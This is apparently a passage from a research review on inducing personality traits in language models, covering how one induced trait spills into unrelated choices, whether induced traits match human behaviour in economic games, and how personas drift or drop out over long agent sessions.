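| Anchor removal: delete phrases that match an available action | Direct matching between the persona and the action | The model may infer the action from the rest of the description; an obscure rewrite may weaken the persona for other reasons |
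| Refusal control: order an agent without a persona to refuse | The possibility that the persona is equivalent to that order | Obedience to broader instructions, such as "be selfish" |
| Unfamiliar task: use invented content and neutral names for the moves | Recall of a well-known experiment and its usual result | The model may recognise the structure, or may simply be worse at the new task |
| Steering without trait words: derive the direction from contrasting behaviour | Obedience to trait words in the context | The direction may encode a stock character, or may resemble the measured behaviour too closely |

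## Spillover: when one trait changes unrelated choices

Even a persona that passes these controls may change more than the experimenter intended. Suppose a prompt makes a model seek risk, and the model also starts choosing brighter colours. If some funds in an investment task have bright brochures and others have dull ones, the experimenter can't tell how much of the change in the model's investments comes from risk-seeking.

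Selective control means that changing a trait changes the choices it should affect and leaves the others alone. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models choose on behalf of a described user. In one question, the options were two phone cases that differed only in colour, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. In another, they were two sales regions with the same expected sales, one variable and one stable. Changing the user from risk-seeking to risk-averse should change the choice of region but not the choice of case. The test needs both questions because a model that ignored the description would always choose the same case, and would look perfectly selective if that were the only question.

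Ren and colleagues measured spillover as the total variation distance between the choices made for the two users:

sensitivity = ½ × sum over the options of |share for risk-seeking user − share for risk-averse user|

If the model picks the vivid case 70% of the time for the risk-seeking user and 40% for the risk-averse one, it picks the muted case 30% and 60% of the time. The sensitivity is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30, twice the 0.15 that the researchers counted as a shift.

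### Users with no preference

The descriptions came in three versions. One didn't mention the user's taste in colour, one gave a preference ("The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes"), and one described the user as neutral ("The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation"). For a neutral user, the model shows no spillover if it chooses the pewter case at the same rate for both levels of risk preference, even if that rate is 80% rather than 50%.

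When the user's other preference was unstated, spillover appeared in all 13 models. Ren and colleagues used online services to access eight models, only two of which, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were proprietary. In these eight, adding a taste for risk to a cautious user's profile increased choices of bolder wallpapers, notification sounds and similar items by an average of 43 percentage points, ranging from 10 in Kimi K2.6 to 80 in Gemini 3 Flash. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the models had to guess the user's taste.

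The other two versions are a fairer test. Ren and colleagues ran them on five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, using 477 held-out cases that paired risk with colour or patience with a taste for audible feedback. When the prompt stated a strong preference, at most 3.6% of cases shifted in any model. When it declared the user neutral, between 37.7% (Qwen2.5 32B) and 76.3% (Gemma 2 27B) of cases shifted, nearly always in the same direction as when the preference was unstated. Declaring neutrality therefore had not removed the association.

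The 477 cases reused only 40 questions, but 160 new questions gave similar results. For neutral users, 51 to 81% of answers to the new questions shifted, in a group of models that included the smaller Qwen3.5 9B instead of Qwen2.5. The number of shifts depended on the pair of preferences. Answers to all 40 questions about vivid and muted colours shifted in every model, while for red and blue hues of equal saturation the number ranged from none in OLMo 2 to 39 in Gemma 2.

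Being forced to choose explains some of the spillover, but not all of it. An indifferent user who has to choose might use any available reason, and the prompt offers only the taste for risk. Ren and colleagues therefore let the models answer that the user was indifferent. On the new colour questions, this option cut Qwen3 32B's average sensitivity from 0.97 to 0.25 but left Gemma 2's at 0.97. OLMo 2's fell almost to zero, but its model of the user also lost about 70% of the intended effect on risky choices.

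### Colour labels on investment funds

To test whether spillover could distort an experiment, Ren and colleagues gave the five models 60 choices between a volatile fund and a stable one. They told the models that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. They measured the effect of risk preference as the share of risk-seeking users who got the volatile fund minus the share of risk-averse users who did. They then swapped the vivid and muted labels between the funds. The table gives the effect in percentage points.

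| Model | No colours | Vivid label on volatile fund | Vivid label on stable fund | Gap between labellings | Colour neutrality reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 99.0 | 98.2 | 44.6 | 53.6 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.5 | 99.1 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 97.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97.0 | 93.8 | 68.2 | 25.6 | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 1.6 | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 97.2 | 84.0 | 87.2 | −3.2 | 64.6% |
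| Average | 97.7 | 95.0 | 69.5 | 25.5 | 86.4% |

The average gap of 25.5 points comes from three of the models. Without colours, risk preference already decided almost every choice, so a vivid label on the volatile fund could add little. A vivid label on the stable fund worked against the intended trait. Using each labelling half the time doesn't solve the problem, because the two effects average about 82 points, well below the 97.7 without colours. Explicitly telling the models to ignore the colours reduced the average gap only to 17.9 points.

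Qwen3 correctly reported 97.5% of the time that the user had no colour preference, yet the labels changed its result by half. Mistral made far more mistakes in its reports, but the labels made almost no difference to its result. Correct reports therefore did not reliably predict whether the colours would affect the choice.

### How the trait reaches the wrong choice

Language models use attention to draw information from earlier tokens. The description of risk preference could therefore affect the colour choice by changing how the model encodes the sentence about colour, or the model could use the description directly when comparing the phone cases.

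Ren and colleagues blocked each route separately. Blocking the first raised the average sensitivity for neutral users from 0.33 to 0.40. Blocking the second, which runs from the options and the final question back to the description of risk, lowered it to 0.07. The reduction ranged from 72 to 88% depending on the model. The models could still report the user's neutrality at least 97.7% of the time.

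A model also relies on this route to make risky choices for a risk-seeking user, and blocking it completely left only 3% of that intended effect. Attention is divided among many components called heads, so the researchers also blocked only the 20% of heads that contributed most to the spillover. This reduced average sensitivity to 0.10, but only 52% of the intended effect remained.

Stating a colour preference works differently. It gives one option such a large advantage that the taste for risk can hardly change the result. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, makes this easier to see:

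probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log-odds))

Suppose a taste for risk adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the vivid case, and an aversion to risk subtracts 2. With a neutral user, the log-odds start at zero, so the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the sensitivity is the difference, 0.76. If the user states a preference for vivid colours and this adds 6, the log-odds become 8 and 4, and the probabilities are 99.97% and 98.2%. The sensitivity falls to 0.02, although risk preference still shifts the log-odds by 2 in each direction. In the actual models, this shift also shrank, typically to between 3 and 14% of its original size.

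This may be why telling a model not to let a disposition affect unrelated choices does so little. In a test on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, that instruction contained the spillover in only 5 of 31 combinations of model, task and persona. An instruction that limited the disposition to decisions about risk or money, and added that the user otherwise had ordinary, understated tastes, contained it in 23. That instruction isn't neutral, though, because it gives the user a preference for understated things.

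A stated preference can also weaken the effect of an unrelated one. When the prompt said the user strongly preferred muted colours, risk preference had less effect on new risky choices. Mistral kept 93% of the effect, but OLMo 2 kept only 12%.

### An invented trait

The word "risk-seeking" might carry associations with bold colours that a plain description of the same behaviour would not. To test this, Ren and colleagues invented a trait called DAX-7 and defined it only through examples of past choices, such as taking variable outcomes over stable ones. The examples shared almost no vocabulary with the 94 questions about unrelated preferences. The table shows the average change in log-odds across the five open models, compared with a prompt that gave no preferences.

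| Description of the user | Risky choices | Unrelated choices |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk-seeking" | 15.5 | 9.1 |
| The same trait in other words | 15.7 | 8.2 |
| Invented name, defined by examples | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Invented name, limited to risky choices | 9.4 | 1.3 |
| Arbitrary code with no meaning | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The invented name produced as much spillover as the ordinary one, so the trait's meaning probably matters more than its name. This rules out a simple form of lexical leakage. The arbitrary code is a weak control because it hardly affected risky choices either. Limiting the invented trait to risky choices cut the spillover by 86% and the intended effect by 46%, but its description also omitted the examples and included a statement that the trait had no known implications for fonts, colours or ringtones.

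Two further results suggest that the models had learned which tastes go together. When 16 worked examples in the prompt reversed the usual pairing of preferences, the spillover reversed in four of the five models and almost vanished in Gemma 2. The associations also seem to form before instruction training. In six pairs of models of this size, the shifts in the version without instruction training accounted for 62 to 81% of the variation in the instruction-trained version's shifts.

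### Bias between social groups

Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested whether a kinder persona also makes a model fairer, which would be a useful form of spillover. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 high or low levels of each HEXACO trait and had them continue sentences about people from different groups. A program scored how positive the text was, from −1 to 1, and the researchers measured bias as the average difference in score between pairs of groups. If three groups score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2. A persona that raises every score by the same amount makes the text more positive but leaves the measured bias unchanged.

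The personas often changed the tone, but few of the 144 changes in the gap between groups were statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini came closest to moving bias from one category to another. With a high honesty-humility persona, its gap between racial groups fell from 0.15 to 0.05, while its gap between religious groups rose from 0.08 to 0.16. In Llama, low agreeableness widened the gap between men and women by 0.28.

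The evidence for redistribution is weak outside GPT-4o-mini. About seven of the 144 comparisons would look significant by chance, and when another language model rescored a sample of the texts, its scores matched the original ones on whether a gap had widened or narrowed only 54% of the time. The evidence that personas don't reliably reduce bias is stronger, because other tests gave the same result. On questions where the correct answer was that nobody could know, no persona consistently reduced the models' reliance on stereotypes, and low honesty-humility greatly increased Llama's.

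### What a manipulation check misses

Passing a manipulation check doesn't show that only the intended trait changed, and asking the model about the other traits may not reveal the spillover. In 515 of 800 comparisons on the new questions, the models in Ren and colleagues' experiment reported the user's neutrality with at least 90% accuracy, but risk preference still shifted their choices. Researchers who vary one trait in a risk study and attribute the whole change in gambling to it are therefore assuming, without having tested it, that they changed only that trait.

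The same problem affects experiments that vary the situation. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If one coach uses technical language, the model may start playing a serious athlete, so the experiment changes the user as well as the coach. Lin and colleagues recommend negative controls, which are questions whose answers the treatment shouldn't change, such as a question about the user's race. They also recommend adding relevant details to the user's description, though the results for neutral users suggest that this works best when the detail is a definite preference.

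A trait experiment could include unrelated choices as negative controls, but it would need enough runs. Total variation distance can't be negative, so random noise raises its average above zero even when the trait has no effect. With 20 runs per condition and two equally likely options, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.13. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem in the open models by reading the answer probabilities directly.

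Activation steering needs the same controls. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that the main obstacle to steering several traits at once is interference between them. It reduces this interference by deriving each new steering direction from activations that the earlier directions have already changed. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) steers one trait at a time. It predicts that the other traits will change too, but leaves measuring this to later work.

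### Correlated traits in people

Human traits are correlated too, so some spillover may be realistic. For example, Ren and colleagues cite research linking thrill-seeking to musical taste. A simulated population in which no two preferences were related would not represent a real one well.

The spillover in these models looks too large for that defence to explain. If risk preference and a taste for vivid colours had a correlation of .20 in people, about 60% of risk-seekers and 40% of risk-avoiders would choose the vivid case, and the difference between them would be a sensitivity of 0.20. When the prompt did not state the second preference, the five open models had average sensitivities between 0.53 and 0.74. The comparison is rough because the prompts described strong and consistent preferences, which should produce larger differences than exist between ordinary people.

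Spillover in models can also follow a different pattern from the one in people. Feng and colleagues used personas to change one of a model's self-reported traits and measured how its other traits moved. They then compared these changes with the correlations between traits among 25,914 people, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When the persona lowered a trait, the similarity was about 0.55 in all three models. When it raised one, the similarity was −0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, −0.11 for Llama and about zero for DeepSeek.

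Realistic spillover would help someone simulating a population, but it would make the effect of risk preference harder to isolate, as it is in studies of people, because traits occur together. Realism also doesn't justify spillover when the prompt says the user is neutral about colour. Some people love risk and don't care about colour, and the models often failed to choose as such a person would even when the prompt described one.

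## Whether models with induced traits behave like people with those traits

A model with an induced trait can resemble people in some respects and not in others. Four standards of likeness are worth keeping apart:

- Same direction: the trait pushes a choice the same way in models as in people.
- Same size: it pushes the choice about as far.
- Same spread: individuals with similar trait scores still differ from one another as much as people do.
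- Same relations among traits: traits that tend to occur together in people also do so in models.

A model with an induced trait can match the direction of the trait's effect in people but exaggerate its size. If half of a group scores high on agreeableness and half scores low, and half of the whole group cooperates in a game, the correlation between agreeableness and cooperation equals the difference between the two cooperation rates. A correlation of .20, about the usual strength in people, then means that 60% of the high scorers and 40% of the low scorers cooperate. A model that always cooperates when given an agreeable persona and never when given a disagreeable one would have rates of 100% and 0%, and so a correlation of 1.0. That effect is five times too large, and there is no variation among characters with the same trait level.

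Matching the direction of a trait's effect in people is the easiest standard to meet by luck, because a guess would be right half the time. Han and colleagues found that models' self-reported traits matched the human direction about that often.

### Unfair offers and electric shocks

*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether induced traits shift models' choices in the same direction as in people, using models that are now old. It used two classic experiments and set each trait with the adjective lists from Serapio-García and colleagues. One experiment was the ultimatum game described earlier, with $10 to share. In the human research the paper cites, people high in agreeableness or openness accept more unfair offers. In the seven models, higher agreeableness also raised acceptance, but higher openness lowered it. The openness result held in GPT-4o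 mini across five different wordings of the persona. Acceptance rarely changed steadily from one trait level to the next, except in GPT-4.

The other was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks. The model continued a story about the teacher 50 times for each persona. In people, agreeableness and conscientiousness are both associated with giving stronger shocks. The table shows the average shock level at which the teacher in the models' stories stopped.

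| Model | No persona | Agreeableness: lowest / highest | Conscientiousness: lowest / highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 / 5.5 | 28.5 / 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 / 24.7 | 33.3 / 33.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 / 15.4 | 19.1 / 25.3 |

Agreeableness had opposite effects in models and people. Agreeable people perhaps oblige the experimenter, whereas the agreeable models wrote stories in which the teacher took pity on the learner, often with remorse and apologies. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the trait worked as a measure of how good or evil the teacher was. The adjectives may explain this, since the low-agreeableness list from the same source includes "immoral" and "dishonest".

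Inducing high or low conscientiousness made no significant difference compared with no persona. Llama's high- and low-conscientiousness personas differed from each other by 6.3 levels, in the same direction as in people, with a *p* of about .03 if all 50 runs counted. This is weak evidence because it comes from one of three models.

Only one of the four effects clearly matched the human direction, but chance alone would produce at most one match 31% of the time. The consistency of the reversals is stronger evidence of a mismatch: openness went the wrong way in all seven models and agreeableness in all three. The human evidence is more limited, because Zakazov and colleagues rely on a single human study for each experiment and give no effect sizes, so they could test only direction. Even the direction can be uncertain in people. *Shyness Weakens the Agreeableness-Prosociality Association via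 Social Self-Efficacy* lists studies in which agreeableness was unrelated or negatively related to giving money away.

### Blending two opposed prompts

Most persona prompts describe extreme characters, while most people are somewhere in the middle. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, tried to reach the middle without writing a new prompt for every level. They gave a model the same task under two prompts, one for a person high in a trait and one for a person low in it. At each step, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is under both prompts, and a program blends the results. The simpler version takes a weighted average:

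blended probability = λ × probability under high prompt + (1 − λ) × probability under low prompt

If "50" has a probability of 80% under the high prompt and 20% under the low one, a λ of 0.25 gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, or 35%. In practice, this version tended to jump between the extremes. Another version, which amplifies the difference between the prompts, changed questionnaire answers more smoothly:

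blended score = score under high prompt + λ × (score under high prompt − score under low prompt)

The program then converts these scores into probabilities. Yeh and colleagues used this version in the dictator game, where the model divided $100 between itself and a coworker. The amount given away correlated with λ at .74 for honesty-humility, .49 for agreeableness and −.03 for emotionality, HEXACO's rough counterpart to neuroticism. They point out that this order matches human research, in which emotionality has little effect on giving. A random ordering of the three traits would match one time in six.

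Honesty-humility explained 4 to 9% of the variance in people's giving, while the setting for the same trait explained 55% of the variance in the model's. The figures for people come from *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, in which honesty-humility had a correlation with giving of .20 when the money was imaginary and .30 when it was real. The corresponding correlations for HEXACO agreeableness were .10 and .07, and neither was significant.

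Part of this gap comes from the design. Human givers differ in income, upbringing and mood, but apart from λ the experimenters varied only the order of the sentences in the persona. The values of λ were also extreme. In the second formula, λ = 0 gives the high prompt's scores and λ = −1 gives the low prompt's. The dictator game used seven values from −30 to 30, so six of them lay outside the range between the two prompts, where typical human scores should fall. Lexical leakage is likely too, because the high prompt for honesty-humility described the model as never taking advantage of others. A fairer comparison would use a questionnaire to find which values of λ correspond to ordinary human scores, and then compare how many dollars the model and people give at those scores.

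Models used in place of human subjects often exaggerate effects, even outside personality research. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, often at a larger size, and also found effects where the original studies had found none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two comparisons in which models' effect sizes correlated with human ones at about .85 and .5 but were too large. A model can therefore help predict which of two effects is larger even if it overestimates both.

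### The same dispute with people and models

Comparing the size of trait effects in models and people is fairer when the models' traits vary as much as people's do. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* comes closer to this by drawing the models' Big Five profiles from the scores of real participants in KODIS. KODIS is a collection of role-played disputes in which a buyer and a seller of a sports jersey meant for a sick nephew argue about a refund, negative reviews and apologies. The researchers compared 248 conversations between people with ones simulated by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

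Agreeableness lowered points in all three models (*p* < .001 in each), but no trait predicted people's points. People were less likely to accept an offer if they were neurotic and more likely to accept one if their opponent was, a pattern that none of the models reproduced.

The human results may not be reliable enough to use as a standard for the models. The analysis tested five traits on each side against three outcomes, for a total of 30 tests. One or two significant results would be expected by chance, and the human data produced two. The agreeableness effect in the models is much too consistent to be chance, but the setup may have contributed to it. The researchers gave agreeable agents a stronger interest in an apology, based on the human data, and told agents to negotiate harder over whatever they valued most.

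### Differences between individuals

A measure that ignores how much people's choices vary can rate a model as more human than an actual person. Suppose that 60% of people give half their money away and 40% give nothing. A model that always gives half matches 60% of people, while a randomly chosen person matches only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns that one such measure, on which models have outscored people, gives the highest score to a player who always makes the most common choice.

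*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to measure anger turn by turn in the KODIS disputes. Pairs of models were angrier on average than pairs of people, but their anger varied less from one dispute to the next. Which model was more like people depended on the measure. GPT-4.1 came closest in both the amount and the variety of anger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had by far the most human mix of negotiating strategies, but its anger was the furthest from the human level.

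*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could reproduce the decisions of particular people. The participants were 522 Korean adults in their thirties who had answered 65 questions about their background, tastes and attitudes. Their answers described them in far more detail than a Big Five profile does, though they were not trait scores. The participants had also decided whether to attend a concert and an art exhibition, and how much they would pay if they could name their own price. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5 72B received each person's answers to the 65 questions and faced the same choices.

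Fewer than 5% of the simulated people matched their originals on every decision, though this figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the participants would have repeated their own answers a month later. Group-level results looked better. Choi and colleagues measured how each part of the profile affected decisions and checked whether the effect had the same sign in models and people. The signs agreed 55–66% of the time when each model relied on its own earlier answers. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 29 effects, and guessing would match at least 19 of 29 signs (66%) about 7% of the time, so even the best of these results isn't clearly better than guessing. Agreement rose to 72–86% when the prompt included the real person's earlier answers, and one variant reached 93%.

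People named a wide range of prices, while the models' prices clustered at a few values. Adding the real answers raised the share of people's concert prices that Qwen2.5 matched exactly from 10% to 34%, but also made its prices less varied. A model can therefore get better at predicting individuals while the spread of its answers becomes less realistic.

Simulated people can also follow their profiles too closely. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) found that profile details explained far more of the variance in belief in misinformation, and in willingness to share it, among simulated people than among real people. Similarly, if every agreeable character in a simulation cooperated, agreeableness would explain more of the variance in cooperation than it does among real people.

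### Steering and the structure of personality

Some steering experiments report closer matches with human psychology. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) induced Big Five traits in eight small models by strengthening or suppressing individual neurons. They compared the effects on reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following tests with predictions from psychology, such as that open people do better on tests of thinking and neurotic people do worse. The effects went in the predicted direction in 14 of 19 comparisons. Chance alone would produce 14 or more matches about 3% of the time.

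That calculation treats the 19 comparisons as independent, which they probably aren't. On average, the models scored better at the socially desirable end of every trait, so most of the matches could arise because steering towards an undesirable character lowers scores more. In the four models of similar size, every setting lowered scores on a test of multi-step reasoning, even desirable ones such as high openness and high conscientiousness. The published figures for individual traits also don't add up to 14 of 19. Even a real match would reveal little about how an agreeable model treats other people, because the test scores don't measure social choices.

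On their test of social skills, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the extraversion feature improved expressiveness and perspective-taking but worsened attention to detail, while raising the neuroticism feature weakened rule-following but improved creativity. They consider these trade-offs consistent with human research, but they didn't count how many predictions failed or compare the sizes of the effects. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes nearly identical results, apparently from the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

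Reproducing the relations among traits is a harder standard because it involves several traits at once. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional calm tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) steered 13 models towards and away from each Big Five trait and scored all five traits in the models' written answers to everyday situations. It checked four of these relations in each model and found the human pattern in 24 of 52 cases (46%).

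50% is the wrong comparison here because a case counted as a match only if all of its correlations, up to four, had the expected sign. Four independent coin tosses would all come up heads about 6% of the time. The correlations aren't independent, so the true chance level is probably higher, but the models still seem to have some of the human structure. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together in ten models. Neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions, as they do in people, in only one model, and no model had all four relations. Prompting also gives a partial match. Feng and colleagues found a human-like pattern when personas lowered a trait but not when they raised it.

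### Recall of psychology or a working disposition

A model with an induced trait could match people with that trait perfectly by reproducing patterns from its training data, which includes psychology papers, textbooks, and many stories about kind and selfish people. A model with an honest persona might give more money because it has learned the published result or how honest people behave in stories. The persona might instead have changed how the model weighs its own gains against other people's, and only then would the model have a disposition that drives its choices.

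Recall and stereotypes would also help explain why models exaggerate the effects of traits. A textbook is more likely to state that agreeable people cooperate more than to describe how much their behavior overlaps with that of less agreeable people. A model that treats the statement as a rule will exaggerate the difference, even though it gets the direction right.

Zakazov and colleagues accept that the models had probably read about the Milgram experiment. But the agreeable teachers behaved like the stereotype of a kind person, which is the opposite of how agreeable people behave in the experiment. This is evidence against the models having recalled that particular finding.

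A test that separates these explanations needs a human result that the model can't have read and wouldn't guess. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports a result that would be hard to guess. It predicted that people high in honesty-humility would give more in a game where giving cost them nothing, but the correlations between the trait and giving were −.06 and −.04. A model that relied on the stereotype would give more when induced to have the trait.

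That result has been public since 2016, so researchers would need to run a new game with new volunteers and keep the results private until they had tested the model. They could first ask the model, without a persona, to predict how each trait affects people's choices. Then they would induce the traits, preferably by steering without trait words, and have the model play the game.

A model's play is informative when the model wrongly predicts how people with the trait play. If it plays as it predicted, it is acting out what it has learned about the trait. Neither recall nor a stereotype can easily explain play that matches people despite the wrong prediction.

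*This human study did not involve human subjects* describes tests of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Some tests used new participants in experiments from that data, and others used experiments left out of it entirely. But the model may have read about a published experiment before fine-tuning, so testing it on one can't rule out that it is recalling what it read.

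## How long an induced trait lasts in extended tasks

Most experiments on induced traits end after one answer or a short game, but a company may want a cautious trading agent to stay cautious for months. To find out whether a trait lasts, researchers need to compare agents with opposite traits at the same point in a task:

E(*t*) = average choice under the high trait at step *t* − average choice under the low trait at step *t*

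retention = E(*t*) / E(0)

Step 0 is the first decision. A retention of 1 means the trait makes as much difference as it did at the start, and 0 means it no longer makes any.

Suppose bold agents begin with 80% of their money in stocks and cautious agents with 40%, so E(0) is 40 points. After 100 days of bad news, the bold agents hold 60% and the cautious ones 20%. Both groups have drifted down by 20 points, but E(100) is still 40 and retention is 1. If the cautious agents had instead risen to 50%, E(100) would be 10 and retention 0.25. A researcher who followed only the bold agents would see the same fall from 80% to 60% in both cases.

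Retention means little when E(0) is close to zero. In the refund disputes, E(0) was zero because every buyer opened with the same demand. The agents' circumstances can also diverge during a task. A bold agent that has lost half its money faces a different decision from a cautious agent that has kept its money.

### Why a trait might fade

The persona prompt may lose influence as the context grows, because a model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in its context. If it spread its attention evenly, a 500-token persona would get half of it in a context of 1,000 tokens but only 1% in a context of 50,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so this only illustrates the direction of the change. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Li and colleagues (2024, not the BIG5-CHAT team), who found significant drift within eight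 rounds of conversation in Llama 2 70B, a model now several generations old.

A trait should weaken gradually if the cause is fading attention, but other causes would remove it suddenly. When a session approaches the limit of what a model can read, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. A summary focused on file names and error messages may leave out a persona that appeared only in the conversation. Software can also fail to resend the persona when it resumes a session.

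Even with a persona still in its prompt, a model may return to its usual character. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate controversial topics for up to 20 turns. The debates began similarly across models but moved towards a style typical of each model, even when the two copies had no opposing roles. When different models debated each other, some changed their partner's style more than others did. If choices drift as style does, agents given opposite traits should converge on the model's usual choices.

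An agent's own actions could make an induced trait outlast its prompt or even grow stronger. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, and a cautious trader that has held cash for 30 days has 30 such decisions in its history.

The format of the conversation history also affects drift. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) compared a standard transcript with one rewritten from the agent's point of view, which marked each line as the agent's own or its partner's. The rewritten version reduced drift in how simulated clients described their concerns and emotions, so some drift may come from confusion about who said what.

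### Drift in the default character

Much of the research on long sessions tracks the helpful assistant that developers train into a model rather than an induced trait. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real 9,643-step session of the coding agent Claude Code at 12 positions. They asked each copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. A fresh model might reply that it has no preferences, while one partway through the session might choose Python.

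Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Ding and colleagues compared these scores with the same model's scores after meaningless filler text of the same length:

drift = score after filler − score after the real session

On five coding-related questions, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Among models tested at all 12 positions, averages ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 hardly at all.

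The drift didn't build up over time. In a larger set of 57 sessions, it was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 compactions. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects to the real history, so the drift seems to come from the kind of text in the context rather than from a gradual loss of the induced character.

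These results are weaker evidence about induced traits than they seem, because the default character comes from training and there was no persona text to lose influence or drop out of a summary. A trait that depends on a prompt could still disappear at a compaction. The size of the drift is also uncertain, because judges from different model families disagreed about whether the average over the 57 sessions was positive or negative. Measures that need no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases, did show a change in style.

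Ding and colleagues also tested a remedy, a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens inserted just before the question. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, then demonstrates a one-line computer command. Scores rose almost to the maximum in nearly every model. But when asked for its favourite language, the model only needs to repeat the reminder that it has no preferences, which is lexical leakage again. On output formats that the demonstration didn't cover, the exchange worked no better than a placebo with the same structure.

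In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured a model's drift using its internal activations. They recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant. A model's position along the resulting direction indicates how close it is to its default character. A similar analysis of 240 traits put "conscientious" and "calm" near the assistant's end and "flippant" and "bitter" near the other. If models return to their default, induced conscientiousness should last longer than induced bitterness.

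Lu and colleagues then ran conversations of up to 15 turns between these models and simulated users. The models drifted only slightly while helping with code or writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mainly on that message, although the message also reflected the conversation so far.

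Lu and colleagues measured models as they answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted coding work with a personal question. A model could behave like an ordinary assistant throughout a task and still answer a personal question unusually, so the two results are not necessarily inconsistent.

To keep a model close to its default, Lu and colleagues limited how far its activations could move. In the formula below, *h* is the activation, *v* is the assistant direction scaled to a length of 1, *h* · *v* is the activation's position along that direction, and τ is the lowest position allowed:

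new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, this method raises an activation at position 3 to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. Ordinary steering adds the same vector every time, but this method intervenes only when the activation is below τ. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on persona-based jailbreak prompts, without reducing overall performance on capability tests. The same limit would probably weaken an induced trait that is unlike the assistant. To preserve such a trait, researchers could try setting a limit along the trait's own direction.

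### When the software drops the persona

In February 2026, an always-on agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The cause was a software fault. The program added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one, so from the second turn onwards the persona appeared only in the conversation history. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, had first suspected that the persona was gradually displaced by automatic "heartbeat" messages telling the agent to check for work.

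When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, compared with none of 20 when the program sent the persona on every turn. Sessions failed as often after one heartbeat as after 15, which is evidence against the persona fading gradually. In a further test, restoring the persona fixed all ten sessions. The conversation history could also preserve the persona for a while. After an exchange with a person that included many details about Paul, none of 20 agents treated Paul as somebody else on the next turn, even though the system prompt no longer mentioned him.

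The loss was easy to miss. When the user's greeting left out Paul's name, ten agents without the persona showed no confusion, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked. The experiment covered one model and one program, and it measured identity, not decisions. An agent that calls itself Claude might still be as cautious as Paul was, especially if its history contains Paul's cautious decisions. Researchers who study persistence should record the system prompt sent at every step, because they could mistake a missing persona for drift.

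### When to remind a model, and of what

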